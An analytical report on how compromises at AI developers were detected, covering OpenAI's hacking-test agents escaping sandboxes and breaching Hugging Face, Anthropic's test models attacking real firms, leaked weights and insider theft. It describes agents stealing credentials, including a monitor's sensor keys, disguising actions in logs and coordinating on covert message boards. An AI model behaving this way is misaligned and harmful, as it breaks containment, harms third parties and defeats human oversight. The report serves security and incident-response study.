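The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July and caused an outage. Outages from overload are common, so this one was weak evidence of an intruder. While restoring the service on 5 July, responders found an administrator account, repositories and add-on programs that nobody had authorised, which were clear proof of a compromise.

OpenAI took the system offline, kept a copy of its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running less than five and a half hours after opening a security incident. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt system failed, which would have reassured anyone checking the repair. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, the company believed it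 had fixed the problem. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt system came online, agents were on the internet again.

One team had seen the message board in May, and on-call staff had seen it in June. But OpenAI writes that in early July the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Without the May and June findings, the July compromise could be seen as a flaw in a supplier's product that OpenAI had closed, rather than as the latest in a series of successful attempts to get out, with more likely to follow.

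The agents also had a reason to keep trying. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### How Hugging Face joined the weak signals

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the compromise was flagged by correlating signals through AI-assisted triage, in which a language model reads the company's security telemetry and separates real signals from the daily noise. For example, a strange file read, a new login and a connection to a file-sharing site might each be too ordinary to justify waking anyone, but a model that reads all three together can detect that they involve the same machine within the same hour.

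Hugging Face published its fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Extracts quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* describe about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which led nowhere. The thousands of failures made the successful steps hard to find. The total differs from the number of events that Hugging Face's detectors had to sort, because the company reconstructed the actions partly from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine they used as a base. More than a quarter of the actions also date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

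The two accounts give different impressions of how well the triage worked. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the later report, several security systems produced signals during the attack, but their severity rating did not rise as it should have, so the signals were not connected while the attack was running. The accounts are compatible if the correlation worked but came late. Hugging Face cut the intruders off on Monday 13 July, after about two and a half days. It has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

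OpenAI's three automated alerts also fell on weekends: a Saturday in June, the Sunday after Independence Day, and Sunday 19 July, at about 5 a.m. in San Francisco. If alerts were spread evenly over the week, all three would fall on a weekend about 2% of the time. However, three alerts is a very small sample, and OpenAI does not mention staffing as a cause.

The agents' behavior may have made them harder to spot, because an alarm that reacts only to damage would miss an intruder that explores without causing any. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the Hugging Face report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was working out, with some caution, what it could do.

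Hugging Face has not published how many false alarms its triage produces or how many intrusions it has missed. The triage's success in this case is evidence that the method can work, but not that it works reliably.

### Models that refused the forensic work

After containing the attack, Hugging Face needed to find out what the intruders had done. It first sent the logs to commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

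Hugging Face estimated that the AI analysis took hours instead of days. It also found far more than a plain scan of the logs would have, because the intruders had encoded much of what they took. According to noze, a plain scan recovered only a quarter of the exposed secrets, so a company that relied on it alone would not have cancelled the rest.

OpenAI invited three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, and they ran into the same obstacle. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that safeguards interfered with their use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis until OpenAI gave them a version without the filters for hacking. Most victims of a break-in can't expect to be given such a version. Hugging Face recommends having a suitable model tested and running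 before an incident, and says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

The researchers also found that the model was a poor investigator. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

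This weakness matters for triage because an intruder can write reassuring explanations into the records the model reads. AI triage is probably safer for grouping related events than for deciding that a group is harmless. Hugging Face used a different model for its forensic work, so the same errors may not have occurred there.

### The matching credentials

OpenAI had a chance to connect the two incidents as soon as Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The announcement described an AI agent system that ran in many short-lived sandboxes and seemed to be built on a tool for security research. OpenAI was running hacking tests with AI agents in sandboxes and had found 11 days earlier that some of the agents had broken out. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

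At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the next alert, about unusual requests to the system that controls identities and permissions. Responders linked the requests to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests at 17:37. According to OpenAI, nothing at that stage pointed to Hugging Face.

The connection emerged on 20 July. The agents had been keeping stolen material in an account at an outside service that OpenAI does not name, and responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files from it. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair.

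Two matching credentials are strong evidence but not proof, because some of the Hugging Face tokens that the agents collected had been public, and an unrelated thief could also have found them. OpenAI therefore wrote only that the match made a shared incident possible. But during its investigation Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, neither of which an unrelated thief would have had reason to use.

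Such matches add up quickly. Suppose OpenAI had initially thought there was a 1% chance that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face attack. If the matching credentials were 1,000 times more likely if its agents were responsible than if they weren't, the chance would rise to about 91%. If the matching account and server name together added another factor of 100, it would exceed 99.9%. These factors are invented, but the real ones could be much smaller and still settle the question.

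Neither company could have reached this conclusion alone, because OpenAI had the agents' files and Hugging Face had the list of what an unknown attacker had stolen. Had they compared account names, server names and credentials when they were in contact on 17 July, they might have found the link three days earlier, before the agents broke further into OpenAI's systems on 19 July. This may not have been possible, since OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the server name. But a company that asks another victim whether its own data is safe loses little by also asking for the attacker's traces and searching its own logs for them.

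### Monitoring after the intruders have its credentials

The 19 July alert came in time to stop the tests, but not to prevent further damage. At 14:43 UTC, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read the 956 stored secrets mentioned earlier, including the sensor credentials of the tool that had raised the alert. Responders began stopping the runs almost three hours later.

Depending on the sensor's permissions, someone with its credentials might be able to switch it off or send false readings in its name. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents did either. Still, from 14:43 onwards, a quiet sensor was much weaker evidence that a machine was clean, because an intruder might have been able to silence it. This doesn't affect the 12:03 alert, which came before the theft. OpenAI began rebuilding the whole affected cluster rather than relying on the sensors to identify safe machines.

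Older records are also open to doubt. OpenAI copied the message board's contents for the outside researchers on 20 July, after the agents had held administrator rights. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to change or delete messages but never succeed. They thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the copy, but could not rule it out. In about 7% of the agents' activity records that they examined, an agent had disguised some of its actions. All these cases were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more successful forgery would be harder to find.

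The usual protection is to send logs to a separate system that the monitored machines can add to but cannot change, and to store that system's credentials elsewhere. Records held by other organisations also help. For example, in *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, a threat-monitoring firm describes finding two public repositories where the agent had stored stolen files and its own tools. The firm retrieved 510 of the 544 items. The upload times run from the afternoon of 11 July to early on 12 July, the period when both companies say the intrusion was escalating. These times independently support part of the timeline at Hugging Face, but they are not evidence about the alerts at OpenAI.

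### How far to trust OpenAI's account

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of how it handled the alerts. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour, and their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the earlier incidents in training and the July attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI set the dates covered and could remove anything that was not public. The researchers saw only one activity record from before 6 July, so they could say very little about the May and June warnings. They also admit that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting decisions.

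Critics have focused on these gaps. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) faults OpenAI for a lack of reflection on its decision-making and safety culture. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) argue that the company missed several chances to spot the activity, and they call the limits of the outside investigation "terrifying". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR itself wants independent researchers to lead or closely review such investigations, run the models involved and analyse their training data. Those researchers would also need the on-call notes and the list of other alerts from the same weeks to judge the alerts.

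The main facts are still credible. A company has little reason to invent warnings that it failed to act on, and Hugging Face's records confirm the dates of the break-in. But OpenAI had reasons to leave things out, so readers can't tell whether there were other warnings or how strongly anyone argued for stopping the tests. Some of this may still come out, since Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

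Even a complete account of one incident would not show how often a port sweep or an outage comes before a serious breach. The lead times may also not apply to other intruders. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the July message board, and an intelligence service would be much less conspicuous. But an outside intruder would not normally have a hacking test to explain its behaviour.

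### Whether an earlier response was possible

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Warning signs look clearer once the outcome is known. A fair test of the staff's decisions uses only what they knew at the time and takes account of the downsides of acting.

By that test, the May signal did not justify predicting an attack on another company, but it did justify an investigation, because the internet access broke a rule whatever its cause. Acting then might also have done more than provide 46 days' notice. According to Willison, OpenAI started training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June with access to Artifactory, where it could benefit from notes earlier models had left. OpenAI confirms that the research model behind most of the intrusion trained while the message board and the route to the internet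 were open. If the company had closed both in May, that model might have had less practice using them.

The decision of 27 June is harder to defend. The responders knew that a hacking test was using a shared system to reach other machines. Pausing the test would have wasted some computing time and delayed some results. If a break-in does 100 times as much harm as a pause, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 1%. The decision would be easier to defend if hacking tests set off dozens of similar but harmless alerts every week, because pausing for each one would have stopped the testing. OpenAI has not published how many such alerts there were.

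On 5 July the company knew that its test agents had taken over an internal system. Agents had found new ways out in both May and June, so it was reasonable to expect another, though nobody could have foreseen the particular flaw they would use next. Restarting the same kind of test within two days, without a special watch for new message boards or outside connections, was a mistake that the staff could have recognised at the time.

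An earlier response might not have prevented the breach, although the headline of Metz and Stone's article suggests OpenAI said it would have. The July repair was quick and thorough, but the agents got around it in two days. Similar repairs in May or June might have delayed the agents only briefly. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but its staff already had more notice than that.

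Keeping the tests stopped would very probably have worked, because OpenAI was running the intruders on its own computers and could have switched them off. Against a human intruder, a company can only close the entry points it knows about.

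## Compromises that outsiders noticed first

OpenAI staff saw several of the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. In other cases, the victim recognises no warning signs and learns of the intrusion from a security firm, a journalist or the intruder.

### How often the news comes from outside

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, reports that victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the break-ins it investigated in 2025, up from 43% in 2024 (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). An outside organisation told the victims in 34% of cases, and the attackers told them in the other 14%.

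Attackers who announce themselves usually want money. In ransomware cases, the attackers were the first to tell the victim 44% of the time. Ransomware made up 13% of Mandiant's investigations, according to a summary on longform.social. Without those cases, the attackers' share of first notifications falls to about 10% and the outsiders' share rises to about 37%. These figures are a better guide for a company that expects thieves to try to stay undetected.

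The median dwell time, from an intruder's entry to discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 9 days when the victim found the intruder and 25 when an outsider did, according to longform.social. Outsiders mostly find intrusions that the victim has already missed, so the longer time doesn't mean they are slow. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as IT workers under false identities. In that time, a thief limited to 10 megabits per second could copy about 13 terabytes, more than three times the size that Brown and colleagues assume for a model like GPT-4.

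The sample in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) is large but far from random. It draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, with technology companies the most frequent targets at 17%, but includes only targeted attacks that Mandiant's consultants worked on. A company that catches an intruder within the hour may never hire a consultant, so the sample probably leaves out many quick detections. It also leaves out all undiscovered intrusions.

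The second omission could be large. If another 50 intrusions stayed hidden for good for every 100 in the sample, victims would have found 35% of all intrusions themselves, not 52%. The median dwell time would be that of the 75th-quickest discovery rather than the 50th, which could mean months instead of two weeks.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group in a private Discord channel reached the model that same day by guessing its web address. Anthropic commented publicly two weeks later, when Bloomberg published the story.

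Most of what is known comes from Bloomberg's reporting, which Fortune (2026) summarises. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group guessed the model's location from Anthropic's past practices, which it knew from data that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training data. The group had used the model continuously since the release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published.

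Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment, and said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems. It did not publicly confirm the contractor's role or the use of the Mercor data.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the first warning came before the model was announced. In March 2026, attackers tampered with LiteLLM, open-source software for connecting programs to AI models, and Mercor had linked its own breach to that attack. After a supplier's breach, companies normally replace the passwords and keys the supplier held. They are less likely to change their naming patterns, because a web address isn't a credential. But an address that outsiders can't guess gives some protection, and Anthropic could have chosen a new pattern for Mythos with very little effort.

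The contractor's access was harder to spot because a valid login doesn't look like an intrusion. A better test would have been to compare the accounts sending requests to Mythos with the list of approved users. Two weeks of steady use should have produced many mismatches. The comparison would have worked only if the supplier's environment recorded who sent each request and Anthropic could read those records.

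Anthropic was still investigating when Jungco described the case in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. The full scope of the access and the identity of the supplier were unclear. Anthropic's statements to the press also do not make clear whether anyone there had noticed unusual requests before Bloomberg asked.

### Three researchers in OpenAI's code

In July 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, got into OpenAI's code repository. They combined a flaw in the third-party software that runs OpenAI's public forum with a mistake in OpenAI's login system. This let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had signed in to the forum, including OpenAI employees, some of whom had connected their accounts to the company's private code.

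rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, give a timeline for 25 July, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | The researchers gain control of the forum |
| 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem through OpenAI's reward programme |
| 13:30–15:30 | They enter employees' accounts, propose a harmless change to the private code as proof, and stop |
| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |

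The researchers sent their first report at least three and a half hours before they entered the employees' accounts, so OpenAI had an accurate warning before the most serious step. The timeline doesn't show when anyone there first read it, and 25 July was a Saturday. The researchers also contacted friends at OpenAI directly, which suggests they didn't want to rely on the official channel alone.

None of the published accounts mentions an internal alarm. OpenAI thanked the researchers for contacting it, and Mint writes that the company "learned about" the intrusion. This wording is consistent with OpenAI hearing about the intrusion from the researchers who carried it out, but the company may have had an alert that it chose not to mention. Its logs recorded the activity, since a later review found "limited reads" of information about private repositories and of code changes.

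Some indirect evidence comes from the researchers' tests of the same kind of flaw at several other large companies. They sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the programs that processed them. They knew of only one company, Shopify, that had detected them, according to TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*. More companies may have done so, since intruders can't see most of their targets' alarms. Repeated crashes are easy to count, but a company that treats each one as an ordinary software fault won't see that they are connected.

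It is also uncertain how much the intrusion exposed. The researchers avoided reading sensitive files, so they can't say what the repository held. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that the repository contains the company's algorithmic secrets but probably not its model weights.

OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 for the flaw in its login system and pointed out that its reward programme explicitly excluded the forum. This exclusion discourages friendly researchers from examining a system whose logins turned out to open employees' accounts too. A company may still have good reasons for such a rule, since another firm runs the forum and may not want strangers attacking it.

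The intrusion took less than three days. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three hackers, told CBS News (*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*) that it would have taken him two to three months without Claude and might take less than a day with the newest models. A company that takes a week to investigate a minor alert might have caught the slower attack in time, but not the faster ones.

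After this intrusion and the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Greg Brockman, its president, said they found and fixed "a number of serious issues". No alarm or outside report had revealed these further vulnerabilities.

### Anthropic's search of old test runs

In July 2026, Anthropic was itself the outsider with bad news for other companies. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar during hacking tests.

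The company searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found suspicious runs on the first day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the second day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports. Irregular, an outside firm, had provided the test environment. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but owing to a misunderstanding between the two firms it did. Claude then broke into the systems of three real organisations:

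- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude used to go further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

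Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by the time it published its account had not noticed the intrusions. The package registry's security systems did catch the malicious package, and removed it after about an hour. To the registry, the package presumably looked like ordinary malware from an unknown account, with nothing to connect it to a test at Anthropic.

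Searching the record of a test run can show when the model entered a system, how it got in and what it copied, because the record contains the commands the model sent and the replies it received. In this case, the record also contained the model's written reasoning. But it can't show what happened elsewhere, such as whether someone later used a password that Claude had exposed.

The search also had to be thorough because the three incidents involved only six runs, or about one in every 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

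Many companies keep logs for 90 days, but Mandiant found that intrusions using one stealthy piece of malware lasted 393 days on average. A company with 90 days of logs that discovers an intruder after 393 days has lost the logs from the first 303, including the record of how the intruder got in. If Anthropic had kept logs for only 90 days, its search of 23 July would have missed anything before 24 April.

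The records had been available for up to three months before anyone checked them for the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal it sooner. The company later ran a far larger search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all the cases came from tests built by the same partner. The larger search apparently added only one model to the three counted in July, which is some reassurance about the rest of the company's records.

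Testing partners can also find problems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that AI agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits. Fortune (2026) describes them as OpenAI's agents, and about half of the accounts had names that referred to the company, such as OpenAIResearcher. Anyone can choose such a name, so the names alone are weak evidence. But a developer that regularly searched the web for its own name could have found these public pages and compared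 the edit times with its own logs.

### LLaMA and Miqu

Sometimes the first public sign of a leak is that a model's weights appear online. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it kept sharing the models with approved researchers. By then the files had spread too widely for anyone to withdraw them.

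In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. People who tried it found it surprisingly capable and noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on social media that it was an old Mistral model and said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The leaked copy carried a watermark and was quantised, meaning that its weights had been rounded to make the files smaller.

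Meta had approved many recipients, and Mistral had given its model to the customer, so neither leak required a break-in, and the copying may have happened on computers whose logs the developers couldn't see.

### How to match a leaked model to its source

An investigator who finds a suspicious model can compare it with the original in several ways.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What can defeat it |
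|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | The original's fingerprint | Any change to the file |
| Comparison of weights | The original weights | Heavy retraining or deliberate scrambling |
| Watermark | The hidden message and the method for reading it | Removal by someone who knows how |
| Comparison of answers | Access to both models | Training that changes the model's style |

A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from the whole file. With SHA-256, a common method, the chance that two different files share a fingerprint by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so files with the same fingerprint are practically certain to be identical. But changing a single bit gives a completely different fingerprint. The method works for a leak like LLaMA's, where people with approved copies could check that the leaked files matched theirs. It would fail for Miqu, because rounding changes every file.

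Rounded weights are still close to the originals, so an investigator can check for a copy by measuring the correlation between the two models' weights. For unrelated models, the correlation should be near zero, typically within about 1/√n for n weights. An 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix in a large model has about 67 million weights, so 1/√n is about 0.00012. Even a correlation of 0.01 would be about 80 times larger, and a rounded copy should have a correlation close to 1. Real weights aren't fully independent, so these numbers are only a guide. A thief can also reorder a model's internal units without changing its answers, and the investigator has to undo this before comparing the weights.

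A strong correlation shows that two models are related, but not how. According to Mensch, Mistral had built Miqu, the leaked model, from Meta's Llama 2. Someone who compared Miqu only with Llama 2 might have found a resemblance and wrongly concluded that Miqu was a hobbyist's modified version of a public model.

Outsiders usually don't have the original weights, so they have to compare the models' answers. This is the weakest method, because two models may answer alike if they had similar training data or if one learned from the other's output. The resemblance between Miqu's answers and Mistral's was a good reason to ask the company, but only Mensch's statement confirmed where Miqu came from.

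A watermark can also show which copy leaked, if the developer gives each recipient a different watermark. A 32-bit message would match an unrelated model by accident about once in 4 billion tries. As far as is known, Meta gave all its approved researchers the same LLaMA files, so even a perfect match with the original would not have shown which of them leaked it. Mensch did not say whether the watermark led Mistral to its customer.

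### Which cases become public

Most of these intrusions and leaks went through another organisation, such as a supplier, a forum host, a testing partner or a customer. Much of the evidence was therefore in records the developer didn't hold, or it looked like permitted use. Better alarms on the developer's own network would not have caught every incident. The developer also needs the right to read its suppliers' logs, and a contact address that someone monitors at weekends.

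The public cases are a poor guide to how often compromises happen or how quickly they are discovered. The Hacktron researchers wanted credit for their work, whoever leaked LLaMA and Miqu published the files, and someone evidently told Bloomberg about the Mythos group. A spy who wants to use a stolen model secretly would do none of this. Suppose half of all intrusions are by people who want attention and half by people who avoid it, and the public learns of 90% of the first group but only 5% of the second. About 95% of the known cases would then involve people who wanted attention.

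Companies also don't publicly disclose every compromise they know about. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 that a hacker had got into its internal messaging system, but the public learned of it only from the New York Times the following year, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*.

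## Court records of employees who took documents

Companies rarely explain how they caught an employee stealing documents, but a prosecution or lawsuit can reveal the details. Two recent cases, one at Google and one at xAI, show when the copying began, what the company noticed and how long it took to understand what it had noticed.

Insiders, like the contractor in the Mythos case, have valid logins, and their jobs also require them to open confidential files. An engineer who opens 50 design documents in a morning may be stealing them or preparing for a meeting, and the log entries look the same in both cases.

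### Comparing people with their own past and their colleagues

Since the access itself is allowed, monitoring has to look for changes in how someone uses it. A typical system records each person's downloads, uploads, connected devices and working hours, and measures how far each figure is from normal:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the day's figure, μ is the person's average, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the figure usually varies. If an engineer uploads an average of 40 megabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 20, a day with 200 megabytes of uploads has a z-score of 8. The system can make the same comparison with the engineer's team and combine the results into a risk score.

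Comparing an employee's activity with their own past can miss someone who has always copied a lot of files, because further copying looks normal. Comparing it with colleagues' activity can catch that person, but it also flags the one researcher on the team who works at night.

Chance alone also produces many high scores. If the figures followed a bell curve, a z-score above 3 would occur about 0.13% of the time. A company that tracked 20 measures daily for each of 5,000 employees would then get about 135 such scores a day, even if no one were stealing. Real behaviour is more erratic than a bell curve implies, so the number would probably be higher.

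According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google's security team gets an "Impossible Location Signal" if an employee's badge opens an office door in one place while their account is in use somewhere else.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres that train its AI models. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports a total of 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors argued that 105 of them contained trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the systems that join thousands of chips into one supercomputer. A limit on outgoing traffic would hardly delay the upload of files this small.

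Ding copied text and screenshots into the Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those rather than the original files. A Google security manager testified that this removed the information identifying Google as the author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). Google's monitoring software relied on such details to flag uploads, according to The Wire China.

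The software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. If that rate held throughout the period of copying, Ding's documents made up about one in every 1.7 million events. He uploaded them unevenly, with 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 within about three months. Ding had taken copious notes since he joined Google, so his note-taking would not have looked unusual for him, but the number of files he sent to personal accounts might have.

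The first known alert came in December 2023. Around 2 December, Ding uploaded 66 files to another personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, and security staff suspected he was planning to change jobs and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator questioned him by video. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement saying he had deleted all copies, and the investigator closed the case.

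Ding was in China during the call. He had founded a start-up there and had presented it to investors in Beijing two weeks earlier. An intern had been scanning his badge in California to make him appear to be at the office, including on the day of the call. The location signal should catch this kind of mismatch, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag it. The intern testified that employees often scanned badges for each other after Google told staff to return to the office. If so, a mismatch alone was weak evidence of theft, but together with the 66 files it was a good reason to keep the case open.

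On about 29 December, Google learned what Ding was doing when an outsider told the company about his presentation. Google suspended his network access within about an hour, searched his activity history and found the uploads going back to May 2022. It did not lock his laptop until the next morning, after he had deleted thousands of PDF files from it.

Google's logs already contained the evidence. If the investigator had searched the same history on 8 December, Google would probably have found the earlier uploads three weeks sooner and had a chance to act before Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. He downloaded them less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, according to the trial evidence described in San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

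Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". He was judging with hindsight, but an investigator can search one person's past uploads with little effort and without accusing anyone.

Ding pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argued that he took the notes to remember his own work and never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that they also said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that they told the jury one item labelled "Confidential" was a cartoon. If that is true, an alarm triggered by the label would produce many false positives.

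On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. According to Miller (2026), in *US jurors convict former Google engineer based on data taken*, jurors said that the way he copied the files had influenced them. This method had helped him avoid detection.

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of the economic espionage charges. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that Ding had at most come to want "to make money off the Chinese government". The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company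 sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

Xuechen Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI and helped train its chatbot, Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents.

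xAI alleges that Li renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. It says that it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software designed to detect exfiltration. The attempt may have failed because xAI kept other logs off the laptop. xAI also says that Li admitted the theft in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present.

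At a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a restraining order but warned that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li also faced a criminal investigation. Judge Rita Lin ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts temporarily. She also barred him from working on generative AI at any competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone. Her provisional order did not decide whether he was liable.

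OpenAI says that Li never joined the company because it withdrew its offer, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI Fires Back*. xAI had also sued OpenAI, but Lin dismissed that case for good on 15 June 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that she ruled xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets.

| Case | First suspicious act | First alert | Discovery | Delay from act to discovery |
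|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | 21 May 2022: uploads to a personal account | 2–8 December 2023: upload of 66 more files | About 29 December 2023, after an outside tip | 587 days |
| Li, xAI (alleged) | 25 July 2025: copying to personal storage | 11 August 2025: routine log review | 11 August 2025 | 17 days |

The difference does not prove that xAI's monitoring was better, because Ding disguised his files and spread the copying over a year, while xAI describes copying on a single day. If Li took the files, even 17 days was too slow to stop him from leaving with them.

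Both accounts of the monitoring come from interested parties. Under US law, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it, so prosecutors and xAI had reason to describe the security favourably, while Ding's lawyers had reason to criticise it.

The two companies also relied on signed statements that files had been returned or deleted. A thief is about as likely to sign such a statement as an honest employee, so a signature is almost no evidence of honesty, though it does make a later lie easier to prove.

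### When the false positive is a person

An employee who is falsely accused can lose a job, a reputation or a visa, which is more serious than the analyst's time wasted on a false alert about a server.

Employees who are about to leave are an obvious group to watch, but many have innocent reasons to copy files, such as saving family photos or payslips from a work laptop. If 1,000 people leave a company and 10 of them take confidential files, a rule that flags unusual uploads might catch 9 of the 10 but also flag a fifth of the other 990. Only 9 of the 207 people flagged, or about 4%, would have taken confidential files.

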